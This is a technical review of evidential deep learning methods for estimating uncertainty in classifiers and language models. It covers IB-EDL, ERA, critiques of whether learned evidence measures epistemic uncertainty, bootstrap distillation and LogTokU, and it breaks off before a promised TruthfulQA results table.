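The argument for an adjustable λ concerns tasks with many classes. If a classifier finds 100 units of evidence for one of 100 classes and none for the others, the standard formula (λ = 1) gives that class a probability of 101/200, or about 0.5. Setting λ to 0.1 raises it to 100.1/110, or 0.91. The extended version, Re-EDL, also removes the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, removing the penalty slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but Chen and colleagues found that keeping it can help on noisy test images, perhaps because smaller outputs reduce overfitting.

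After these deletions, little remains of the original method except its formula for probabilities. Chen and colleagues argue that this formula is the essential part. When they used it in place of softmax with ordinary losses, detection of unfamiliar images improved by more than four percentage points. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from how the network uses the size of its logits rather than from training a distribution over probabilities.

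### IB-EDL: a cost on large logits

Li and colleagues keep the "+ 1" and the variance term but add a cost on the logits, which they call pre-evidence. Their method, IB-EDL, uses an information bottleneck, a training principle for deciding what an intermediate quantity Z should retain about an input X. Training maximizes

I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X)

Here Y is the answer, I is mutual information, and β sets the price of retaining information. Z should help to predict the answer while containing as little other information about the question as possible. In IB-EDL, Z is the set of pre-evidence values, and the model predicts a normal distribution for each one. Training then proceeds in four steps:

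1. For each option, the model outputs a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. This requires a second output layer, which starts as a copy of the original one.
2. The software draws 20 sets of pre-evidence values from these normal distributions.
3. It converts each set into evidence and Dirichlet parameters, computes the squared-error loss including the variance term, and averages the 20 results.
4. It adds β times a penalty that measures the distance of the predicted distributions from the standard normal distribution:

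penalty = ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 2 ln σₖ)

The μₖ² term penalises pre-evidence more heavily as it grows, so the labelled option's evidence has a finite optimum. IB-EDL has no separate penalty on wrong options.

Earlier bottleneck methods usually chose Z from a layer inside the network and trained the later layers to approximate the probability of Y given Z. If the approximation is poor, training may no longer maximize a valid lower bound on I(Z, Y). Choosing pre-evidence as Z avoids this problem because the softplus and Dirichlet formulas give the probability exactly. But the proof covers a logarithmic loss, and Li and colleagues train with squared error because it is more stable, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to their method.

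To answer a question, the software averages 20 draws of pre-evidence and calculates the Dirichlet parameters from that average. With a spread of 1, the average typically differs from μₖ by only about 0.22, so the spread has little influence on the final confidence, although it does affect training.

The strength β partly controls overall confidence. If we ignore the random draws, the published loss for a four-option training question that the model can fit perfectly is lowest at a confidence of just under 0.8 when β is 0.001 and about 0.96 when β is 0.000001. Li and colleagues used the larger value for Llama2-7B on ARC-C, where the model gets about 68% of test questions right, and the smaller one on SciQ, where it gets 91% right. They chose β by grid search for each combination of model and data set, but don't state which data they used to compare the candidate values.

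The method adds little computation. For Llama2-7B, the second output layer adds 1.95% to the parameter count and 1.98% to the total computation, even if the options are the whole vocabulary. In a speed test with Llama3-8B, IB-EDL answered 68 questions per second, compared with 70 for the ordinary fine-tuned model, 26 for an ensemble of three and 6 for Laplace-LoRA.

### Calibration on familiar questions

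Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters and ran each test three times. Four of the six data sets are on science: ARC-C, the easier ARC-E, OpenBookQA and SciQ. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge and RACE tests reading comprehension. On ARC-C, IB-EDL reduced Llama2-7B's ECE from 30.1% to 6.4%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 68%. It reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 19.7% to 2.8%, with accuracy at 80–81%. The table gives the ECE for Llama3-8B on all six sets, in percent.

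| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 19.7 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 18.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Plain EDL | 6.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| I-EDL | 5.1 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| R-EDL | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| IB-EDL | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

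IB-EDL had the lowest ECE of the nine methods tested in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and data set. Its gains were largest where ordinary fine-tuning did worst. On SciQ, where ordinary fine-tuning already gave fairly good calibration, plain EDL nearly doubled Llama3-8B's ECE, and Laplace-LoRA's ECE of 2.5% was lower than IB-EDL's 3.9%. For Mistral-7B on SciQ, IB-EDL and ordinary fine-tuning both had an ECE of 5.0%.

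IB-EDL's advantage over Laplace-LoRA almost disappears under NLL, a proper scoring rule. IB-EDL had the lower NLL in nine of the 18 combinations, Laplace-LoRA in eight, and they tied in one. Laplace-LoRA is much slower, so IB-EDL still has the advantage when speed matters.

The large improvement on ARC-C started from an overconfident baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning left Llama2-7B with an error rate of 32% and an ECE of 30%, which means it was almost certain of nearly every answer. Any method that lowers confidence across the board would remove most of that calibration error. A system that always reported a confidence of 0.68 and divided the rest equally among the other three options would have an NLL of 0.98, slightly better than IB-EDL's 1.03. The equivalent constant prediction for Llama3-8B would have an NLL of 0.69, the same as IB-EDL's. This comparison favours the constant prediction,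 because it assumes that the developer knows the test accuracy. But on RACE, IB-EDL's NLL for Llama3-8B was 0.35, well below the 0.50 that a constant prediction would achieve, so there its probabilities did distinguish easier questions from harder ones.

Neither the main tables nor the appendix compares IB-EDL with temperature scaling, which would have been the natural comparison. The appendix describes only an adjustment for IB-EDL itself, which subtracts a multiple of σₖ from each Dirichlet parameter. The experiment therefore shows that IB-EDL corrects much of the overconfidence from ordinary fine-tuning, but not that it does so better than rescaling the logits by a temperature would.

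### When evidential models are too unsure

Some of plain EDL's high ECE on SciQ comes from underconfidence. Llama3-8B answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 6.9 percentage points of the 11.1% ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least 4.2. For Llama2-7B, plain EDL had an ECE of 18.7% at an accuracy of 90.1%, so underconfidence accounts for at least 8.8 points.

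The added prior is one plausible cause. With four options, 20 units of evidence for one and none for the others give a confidence of (20 + 1)/(20 + 4), or 0.875. Reaching 0.95 takes 56 units, and because softplus is nearly linear for large values, the logit must also be about 56. With softmax, the logit only has to exceed each of the other three by about 4. Li and colleagues note that pre-evidence typically lies between −2 and 2, and within that range evidential confidence for four options cannot exceed 0.48. Training therefore has to move the logits a long way to reach high confidence, and the loss becomes very flat as they move.

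The network can learn to output enough evidence to outweigh the prior, so the prior doesn't make underconfidence inevitable. Training also pushes the evidence to grow without limit, which raises confidence, so calibration depends partly on when training stops. R-EDL's ECE on SciQ was only 3.2% for Llama3-8B, which is consistent with the prior being part of the problem. But R-EDL also removes the variance term, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. I-EDL, which penalizes excess evidence, had a higher ECE than plain EDL on four of the six data sets for this model, so restricting evidence can replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

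### Training on wrong labels

Li and colleagues also changed the labels of 30% of the training questions at random and tested the models on questions with correct labels. IB-EDL was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all 18 combinations. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on ARC-E, from 66.3% to 85.2%. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on three of the data sets.

| Method | ARC-C accuracy | ARC-C ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE | SciQ accuracy | SciQ ECE |
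|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 57.7% | 13.3% | 78.8% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 16.3% |
| Plain EDL | 69.4% | 11.0% | 85.6% | 41.3% | 92.9% | 48.4% |
| R-EDL | 71.3% | 14.5% | 85.7% | 35.1% | 93.6% | 41.9% |
| IB-EDL | 68.5% | 6.7% | 86.1% | 17.4% | 93.5% | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute IB-EDL's accuracy to the bottleneck, which they say filters out misleading signals. But plain EDL has no bottleneck and was about as accurate on these three sets. The squared-error loss may explain much of the gain, because it has an upper limit. Cross-entropy has no such limit, so a wrong label on a question the model would otherwise answer confidently produces a very large loss, which pushes the model to memorize the mistake.

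Ordinary fine-tuning had a lower ECE than IB-EDL, indicating better calibration, in 15 of the 18 combinations. The paper highlights only the best evidential methods in its ECE comparison because it says the others are less accurate. IB-EDL had the lower NLL, a measure that takes accuracy into account, in 13 of the 18.

Some underconfidence is inevitable in this test. If a model learns that 70% of labels of a certain kind are right and reports 70% confidence, it will look underconfident on a clean test set where its accuracy is 93%. Its ECE would be about 23%, close to IB-EDL's result on SciQ.

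Plain EDL's ECE of 48.4% is much worse, and the penalty on wrong options could explain it. When a label is wrong, the penalty falls on evidence for the true answer. Suppose the model can't tell which labels are wrong and assigns evidence only to the answer labelled correct 70% of the time. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest at about one unit of evidence, which gives a confidence of 0.40. Plain EDL's accuracy and ECE on SciQ imply a similar average confidence, about 0.45, if it was underconfident throughout. R-EDL's ECE was nearly as high despite its adjustable prior, so the prior is unlikely to be the main cause.

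### ERA: evidence about what a system can answer

The Dirichlet distribution can describe things other than answer options. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses it in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. The system should answer if either the model's memory or the passages contain the answer, and otherwise say "I don't know". ERA sorts questions into four situations, according to whether the model can answer without help and whether the passages contain the answer.

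Two small output layers estimate evidence for these situations, one from the question with the passages and the other from the question alone. Both use softplus, add 1 to the evidence to get the Dirichlet parameters, and include the penalty on wrong classes. Training replaces squared error with the average cross-entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, which is ψ(α₀) − ψ(αₖ) for the correct class k.

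Each layer's belief masses are then added up into a "supported" mass S and an "unsupported" mass U, with the uncertainty mass left over. The conflict between the layers is

κ = S₁U₂ + U₁S₂

where 1 refers to the question alone and 2 to the version with passages. If S₁ = 0.6, U₁ = 0.2, S₂ = 0.1 and U₂ = 0.7, the conflict is 0.44. High uncertainty in either layer leaves less mass for S and U, so it lowers the conflict score. During preference training, ERA gives an example the weight 1 + κ(1 − u₂), where u₂ is the uncertainty mass with passages. Here u₂ is 0.2, so the weight is 1.35. The model therefore learns most from questions on which the layers disagree and the passages give clear evidence.

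Shin and colleagues interpret κ as conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved text, but their definitions don't quite support this. A question counts as "supported" if the retrieved passages contain the answer, whether or not the model's memory does too. If only the memory contains it, the question counts as unsupported. Both layers also train on the same labels, so the layer without access to the passages has to predict whether they contain the answer. Two layers that predicted the labels perfectly would always agree. A high κ may therefore mean only that it was hard to predict from the question alone whether the search would find the answer.

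ERA nevertheless performed better than Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that uses preference training to teach a model when to decline. The main score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of answers with the quality of decisions to decline. With Qwen3-8B, ERA scored 0.545 and Divide-Then-Align 0.465. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.604 and 0.524. Most of the gain for Qwen came from better answers. With ERA, Qwen declined only 41% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 48% with Divide-Then-Align.

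The evidential layers had lower average confidence than a version trained with ordinary cross-entropy (about 0.77 versus 0.87) and lower ECE in all four situations. Since the layers classify situations, these figures appear to measure the calibration of that classification, not of the final answers. The cross-entropy version also had a lower combined score, which is some evidence that the Dirichlet loss contributed to the result.

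## Does learned evidence measure what a model does not know?

Users of evidential methods read a low total concentration as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. According to Gao and colleagues, most current discussions treat the uncertainty from the standard method as epistemic. If that reading is right, total concentration should rise as the training set grows, because more data reduce epistemic uncertainty. It should also depend on the data, not on a setting the developer chooses, and be low for inputs unlike the training data.

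The Dirichlet formulas don't guarantee any of this. An evidential network doesn't count labels, so it has to learn in training how much evidence to output.

### What single labels can teach

A training example contains the right answer but not the right amount of evidence. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a loss function that could make up for this, an equivalent of a proper scoring rule that would reward reporting the true distribution over probabilities. According to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024), Bengs and colleagues concluded that virtually no such rule exists.

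Suppose that Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) is the right distribution for one kind of question and Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) for another. If we draw a probability vector from either distribution and then draw a label from that vector, the label is A 70% of the time, because the probabilities of a single label depend only on the distribution's mean, which is the same in both cases. Any output the network gives therefore has the same average loss on both kinds of question, so the same output is best for both. Training on single labels can't teach the network to treat them differently.

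Shen and colleagues object that this result covers only losses that depend on a sampled label, whereas evidential methods minimize a KL divergence from a target distribution. The objection holds for methods that build the target from several models' predictions. But ordinary evidential training builds its target from one label at a time, so its average loss still depends only on how often each label occurs.

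In an earlier paper, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs and colleagues required that epistemic uncertainty fall as data accumulate and that the distribution shrink to a single probability vector with unlimited data. They argued that a common evidential loss fails one requirement or the other at several strengths of its penalty. The distribution shrinks to a point at once if there is no penalty, however few the data, and never does if the penalty is strong. They claimed that uncertainty doesn't fall steadily if the penalty is weak.

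Shen and colleagues report that the proofs for both penalized cases wrongly take the differential entropy of a single point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. After correcting this error, they reject the claim about weak penalties but find that the claim about strong penalties holds for a penalty of any strength.

### Comparison with retrained classifiers

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for how wide the distribution should be. If we collected many training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary classifier on each, the classifiers' predictions for a given input would differ. Their spread would show how much the prediction depends on which examples the training set contains. Under their standard, an evidential network's output should resemble this spread, which they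 call the reference distribution.

In the simplest case, A is the right answer to 70% of questions of some kind, and a classifier learns the frequency it observes. The standard deviation of the learned frequency is 0.046 with 100 labels and 0.0046 with 10,000. To match these spreads, an evidential network would need a total concentration of about 100 and 10,000, respectively.

The paper then examines existing losses. If the loss depends only on the mean probabilities, many Dirichlet distributions fit equally well, and the result can change from one training run to the next. If the loss is averaged over the whole distribution, as in Sensoy and colleagues' method, then without a penalty, a distribution concentrated at a single point is among the best solutions. Developers prevent this collapse by adding a penalty that pulls every output towards a flat distribution. According to Jürgens and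 colleagues, the penalty's strength sets an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of uncertainty divided among the training examples.

Their theorem about this budget shows only that, for any source of data, the output differs from the reference distribution for some penalty strength and some input. A developer could still choose a strength that happens to suit one data set. But a strength that suits 100 labels wouldn't suit 10,000, because the reference distribution narrows as labels are added while the budget stays the same.

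Jürgens and colleagues tested the comparison in a simulation of a two-class problem with a single input number between 0 and 0.5. The true probability of one class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back. They estimated the reference distribution by training a small network on 100 fresh data sets, at sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, the evidential network's intervals were extremely narrow, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty widened the intervals, but they remained far from the reference at all five strengths tried, from 0.001 to 0.5, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data.

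### The distribution that training aims for

Shen and colleagues go further and derive the exact distribution that many evidential losses favour. For a four-option question labelled A, let the target be Dir(1 + ν, 1, 1, 1), which is the flat distribution plus ν units of evidence for the labelled answer. The developer chooses ν. Training minimizes the average divergence of the network's output from these targets:

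loss = E[KL(output ‖ Dir(1 + ν · label))] + γ · E[KL(output ‖ Dir(1))]

Here "label" is a vector with 1 for the labelled option and 0 for the others. The first average is over the training examples and the second over stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. Methods that use no stand-ins set γ to zero.

Several losses with different origins are versions of this one. A later form of Prior Networks uses it directly, while Malinin and Gales' original form reverses the two arguments of the KL divergence. The Belief Matching loss comes from variational inference, and the Posterior Networks loss comes from a general rule for updating beliefs. Both are the average of −ln p for the labelled answer, plus a penalty of 1/ν times the divergence from the flat distribution. This sum equals the first term above, up to a constant factor and an added constant. A version of the squared-error loss also fits if a normal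 distribution replaces the usual probability of a label.

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 5.1, gives the optimum. The proof is short for the ordinary case with a flat prior. The log-density of the target for label k is a constant plus ν ln pₖ. Averaging this over labels that occur with true probabilities ηₖ gives

constant + ν Σₖ ηₖ ln pₖ

This is the log-density of another Dirichlet distribution, so the best output for an input is

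Dir(1 + νη)

where η is the vector of true class probabilities. Take four options, ν = 16 and true probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The optimum is Dir(12.2, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6), which has a total concentration of 20 and an uncertainty mass of 0.20. The network reports the true probability of 0.7 as 12.2/20, or 0.61.

If A is certain to be right, the optimum is Dir(17, 1, 1, 1), and if all four answers are equally likely, it is Dir(5, 5, 5, 5). The parameters sum to 20 in both cases, whether the developer has a thousand training examples or a million. In the example above, the spread of A's probability is what one would expect after observing about 20 labels, however many the network has seen.

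The table shows the optimum for the same question at three penalty weights. It splits the uncertainty with the entropy formulas introduced earlier.

| Penalty weight (1/ν) | Optimum | Probability of A | Uncertainty mass | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | Dir(12.2, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6) | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1.027 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 11, 11, 11) | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.959 | 0.014 |
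| 0.0001 | Dir(7001, 1001, 1001, 1001) | 0.70 | 0.0004 | 0.941 | 0.00015 |

The true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.940 nats in every row. A small penalty brings the reported probability and the aleatoric part close to their true values, so it also helps calibration. But the epistemic part falls by a factor of more than 400 from the first row to the last, even though the model has learned nothing more about the question.

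Shen and colleagues checked both effects on CIFAR-10. They trained evidential networks on different amounts of data and measured average mutual information on held-out images. Test accuracy rose with more data, while mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric part changed with the penalty weight, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem applies only to the optimum for a fully flexible network with unlimited data, on inputs like those in training. Real networks stop short of that optimum, and their evidence may vary between familiar inputs in ways that happen to be informative. The loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs unless the developer supplies examples to stand in for them. A network trained on science questions could therefore output a total concentration of 5 or 500 for a question about contract law without any change in its training loss.

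### Evidence that follows the labels

The original method of Sensoy and colleagues doesn't penalise evidence for the labelled option. Shen and colleagues write the penalty as if it applied to all evidence, so the formula Dir(1 + νη) doesn't quite describe the original method. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) calls this omission one of the original method's two main drawbacks and argues that it worsens the uncertainty estimates.

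With the original penalty, total concentration can differ between familiar inputs depending on how consistent their labels are. If a certain kind of question always has the label A, evidence for A grows without limit. If the label is A only 70% of the time, the best amount of evidence is about one unit, as calculated in the previous section, which leaves an uncertainty mass of 0.8. Low evidence then indicates conflicting labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more examples wouldn't increase the evidence.

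The same reasoning extends to I-EDL, R-EDL and IB-EDL. Each computes its loss from one example and one label at a time, so for a flexible enough network, the best output depends only on the label probabilities and the method's settings, not on the number of examples. Shen and colleagues' exact formula doesn't cover I-EDL, but they expect I-EDL to fit an arbitrary target too.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found signs that trained networks mix the two kinds of uncertainty in this way. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify text from four data sets, and trained an image network on handwritten digits. They then tested whether simple classifiers could recover the correct class from the total concentration alone. The table gives results for the best of three such classifiers.

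| Data set | Classes | Accuracy from total concentration alone | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Blog posts, author's gender | 2 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Newsgroup posts, topic | 20 | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 37.9% | 98.1% |

If total concentration measured only how much the model knew about a review, it should not reveal whether the review was positive. On the film reviews, however, nearly all the values within each class were the same. The total can therefore indicate which class the model predicts, but it can hardly distinguish a familiar kind of positive review from an unusual one.

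Davies and colleagues attribute the effect to the penalty on wrong options, which removes evidence from classes that the network often confuses. Across 90 networks trained on the digits, accuracy on a digit had a correlation of −0.9975 with uncertainty about that digit. For Prior Networks, the correlation was only −0.40, and total concentration identified the class of a film review 55% of the time. Prior Networks can also learn how to set the total from the stand-ins used to train them.

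The evidence for this explanation is weaker for text than for images. Davies and colleagues measured the correlation with errors only on images of digits, and they do not explain why the effect is so much stronger in language models. BERT is also much smaller than current chatbots.

### Why evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs

Evidential networks often separate familiar from unfamiliar images well. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detectors, which use the overall level of a classifier's logits. The energy of an input is

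E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If a network computes its Dirichlet parameters as αₖ = exp(zₖ), then the energy is −ln α₀, so energy and the total concentration α₀ rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order.

Energy-based methods and Prior Networks can also be trained in similar ways. One energy-based method combines cross-entropy with penalties that push the energy below one threshold for familiar inputs and above another for stand-ins. A Prior Network with four options and ν = 16 is trained toward a total of 20 on familiar inputs and 4 on stand-ins, which correspond to energies of −3.0 and −1.4. The developer sets the levels in advance in both methods. These levels help separate the two groups of inputs, but they don't estimate how much the network knows about either.

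Two experiments support this reading. In one, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.0001, and smaller weights always improved detection of unfamiliar images. With ten classes, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the target total from 20 to 10,010. A developer who tunes the method for detection would therefore choose a very large total, regardless of the size of the training set.

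The researchers also replaced the Dirichlet loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the output and target parameters. Detection was about as good as before, which suggests that the probabilistic derivation adds little to it.

Belief Matching, which uses neither stand-ins nor a model of the data's density, doesn't always detect unfamiliar inputs. On simulated points in three clusters, it couldn't distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, but on CIFAR-10 it detected four kinds of unfamiliar images with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.99. The loss is the same in both cases, so its success on CIFAR-10 probably depends on the features that an image network learns.

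Jürgens and colleagues also accept that evidential methods can be useful in practice. Finding unfamiliar inputs requires only that they receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones, so the absolute values don't need to mean anything. But the absolute values do matter for other uses, such as applying a fixed uncertainty mass threshold of 0.4 across models with different penalties.

### Counting nearby training data

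Posterior Networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, try to tie evidence to the amount of training data near an input. The network first reduces the input to a short vector of features, z. For each class, a density model then estimates how common such features are among the training examples with that label. The evidence is this density multiplied by the number of examples:

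αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · density(z | class k)

For a class with 1,000 training examples, a density of 0.05 gives 50 units of evidence and a density of 0.00001 gives 0.01. Far from all the training data, every density should be close to zero, so the output returns to the flat distribution, but an ordinary evidential network has no mechanism that makes this happen.

The loss still has the fixed optimum described above, even though the formula resembles real counting. The network also learns the features and densities during training, so it can adjust them to reach the same total with more or fewer examples. Shen and colleagues found that mutual information stayed almost constant across training-set sizes in the methods they examined, which included Posterior Networks.

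Density models can also fail when the features don't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with only two features so that they could plot the feature space. The density model correctly gave high uncertainty to empty regions of the plot, but the network mapped unfamiliar images into the same regions as familiar ones. Natural Posterior Networks, a successor with a single density model, had AUROCs of only 0.15 to 0.26 for detecting unfamiliar inputs with mutual information, and 0.55 to 0.70 with differential entropy.

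Training on stand-ins has its own difficulties. Earlier papers reported conflicting results for Prior Networks. Shen and colleagues traced the conflict partly to batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch of examples, and found that removing it improved detection.

### Learning from many retrained models

Shen and colleagues locate the underlying problem in the use of a single set of weights. A single trained network contains no record of how its predictions would have changed with different data. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, creates that variation and then trains one evidential network to reproduce it:

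1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80% of the examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset with cross-entropy.
3. Run all 100 classifiers on every training input and collect their probability vectors.
4. Train one network to output, for each input, the Dirichlet distribution that best fits those 100 vectors.

The target now depends on the data. If the classifiers agree more closely as the training set grows, the final network learns a higher total concentration. In a test on images, the network's mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the researchers added training data, unlike that of the other evidential methods.

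The table compares how well models trained on CIFAR-10 detect unfamiliar images using mutual information, measured by AUROC. Ensemble distillation and dropout distillation follow the same approach but get their variation from 100 random starting points and 100 runs with dropout, respectively.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet photographs | Distorted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
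| Prior Network, later form | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Posterior Network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Original evidential method | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| I-EDL | 0.913 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.951 |
| Belief Matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

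On this data set, bootstrap distillation was only slightly better than Belief Matching on average (0.949 compared with 0.943), and dropout distillation was worse than the original evidential method. Distillation had a larger advantage after training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Ensemble distillation averaged an AUROC of 0.76, while the original method averaged 0.67 and was no better than chance on distorted images. So a method that represents epistemic uncertainty more soundly doesn't always detect unfamiliar inputs much better, particularly on easier tasks.

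With distillation, the final network needs only one pass per input, but the developer first has to train 100 models. Detection improved as the number of models rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100, so using fewer models makes detection worse. For a language model, even 100 small adapters would require 100 fine-tuning runs.

The spread is also only an approximate measure of ignorance. Any two subsets share many examples, so the classifiers are more alike than if each were trained on fresh data. For a simple average, the standard deviation across 80% subsets is only half what it would be across fresh data sets of the full size. The method also assumes that the classifiers will disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but they might all make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues leave a full mathematical analysis to future work.

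### Recent defences

Two later papers have tried to give evidential deep learning a firmer theoretical basis. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret it as a generalized form of Bayesian inference, with separate choices of prior, updating rule and training objective. They relate existing variants to this framework and use an asymptotic analysis to characterize evidential uncertainty. They describe their own version's experimental results as comparable on classification, uncertainty estimation and detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* also rebuilds the method within a probabilistic framework, and uses it to justify adding 1 to the evidence, a step that previously lacked a principled derivation.

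A Bayesian derivation doesn't by itself answer the objection. The loss for Posterior Networks also comes from a general rule for updating beliefs, and Theorem 5.1 still applies to them. One can interpret Dir(1 + νη) as a flat prior updated with ν observations, but those observations are imaginary if the developer chooses ν without regard to the data.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges the theoretical critiques and makes the more modest claim that a more expressive family of distributions and a different loss reduce the problems in practice. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead maintains that the link between total evidence and epistemic uncertainty still lacks a rigorous justification, and turns to possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory for representing incomplete knowledge. *Density-Informed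 Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) also accepts the main criticisms, and its title suggests a return to density as a source of evidence.

Better detection scores can't settle this disagreement, because an energy-based detector can achieve them too. A more direct test would keep a method's settings fixed, increase the amount of relevant training data and measure whether total concentration rises on the inputs that the new data cover. Bootstrap distillation passed a version of this test on images, but it required training 100 models.

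## Reading evidence from a finished model's logits

Bootstrap distillation requires many rounds of training. Deriving a Dirichlet distribution from a finished language model's logits takes much less compute and leaves the model unchanged. LogTokU uses the logits as they are, while the Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) trains a small extra network to rescale them first. The choice between them depends partly on whether ordinary training makes the overall level of the logits meaningful.

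### Raw logits as Dirichlet parameters

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked a LLaMA-2 model to name a president, a question with many right answers. The most likely first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model could continue with Barack Obama, Abraham Lincoln or others. The top probability was very high on a question about the future of the universe, where they say the model had learned only one hypothesis. Going by probability alone, the answer to the easy question looked less reliable than the answer to an unsolved physics problem.

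Ma and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. Suppose a model saw one question three times in training, with the answers a, b and c, and another question 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. It might assign each answer a probability of one third in both cases. Ma and colleagues expect higher logits for the second question, because each training example raises the logit of the correct token, but the softmax discards this difference.

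At each position in the output, LogTokU (short for "logits-induced token uncertainty") takes the K highest logits and uses them directly as the Dirichlet parameters α₁ to α_K. The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected entropy, from the formula given earlier. The epistemic uncertainty is

K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

This equals 1/(1 + the average of the top K logits). Each of the two measures can be high or low, which gives four combinations. For each combination, the table shows four invented logits and an example token that Ma and colleagues take from a LLaMA-2 answer to a medical question. The softmax covers only the four invented logits.

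| Top four logits | Highest softmax probability | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Interpretation | Example token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.17 | The model lacks knowledge | "Chromium", recommended for diabetes |
| 12, 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.18 | It lacks knowledge but has a suggestion | "Glucomannan", which it had already named |
| 40, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 | It is sure of one token | "has been" |
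| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.04 | It knows several suitable tokens | A comma |

The first and last rows have the same highest probability, as do the two middle rows, but the epistemic uncertainty differs within each pair. LogTokU is meant to use this difference to distinguish a model that has learned the names of many presidents from one that has learned none.

However, the Dirichlet mean no longer matches the model's softmax probabilities. Logits of 20 and 18 give softmax probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but the mean of Dir(20, 18) is 0.53 and 0.47. The Dirichlet's aleatoric uncertainty is 0.68 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities is only 0.37 nats. LogTokU's score can therefore be used to rank answers, but a developer who wants calibrated confidence would have to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities on labelled data.

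### Scoring whole answers

Ma and colleagues define a token's reliability as 1 divided by the product of its two uncertainties. An answer's score is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens. A comma that many other tokens could replace has low epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't lower the score the way it would with ordinary entropy.

They intend only the first row of the table, where both uncertainties are high, to count as unreliable. But the formula gives the four rows reliabilities of 4.6, 5.9, 17 and 19, so the second row scores almost as badly as the first. In this example, the score mostly follows the average logit.

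The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer counted as correct if its score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, exceeded 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with Llama-3-8B as the judge instead. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over six LLaMA models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

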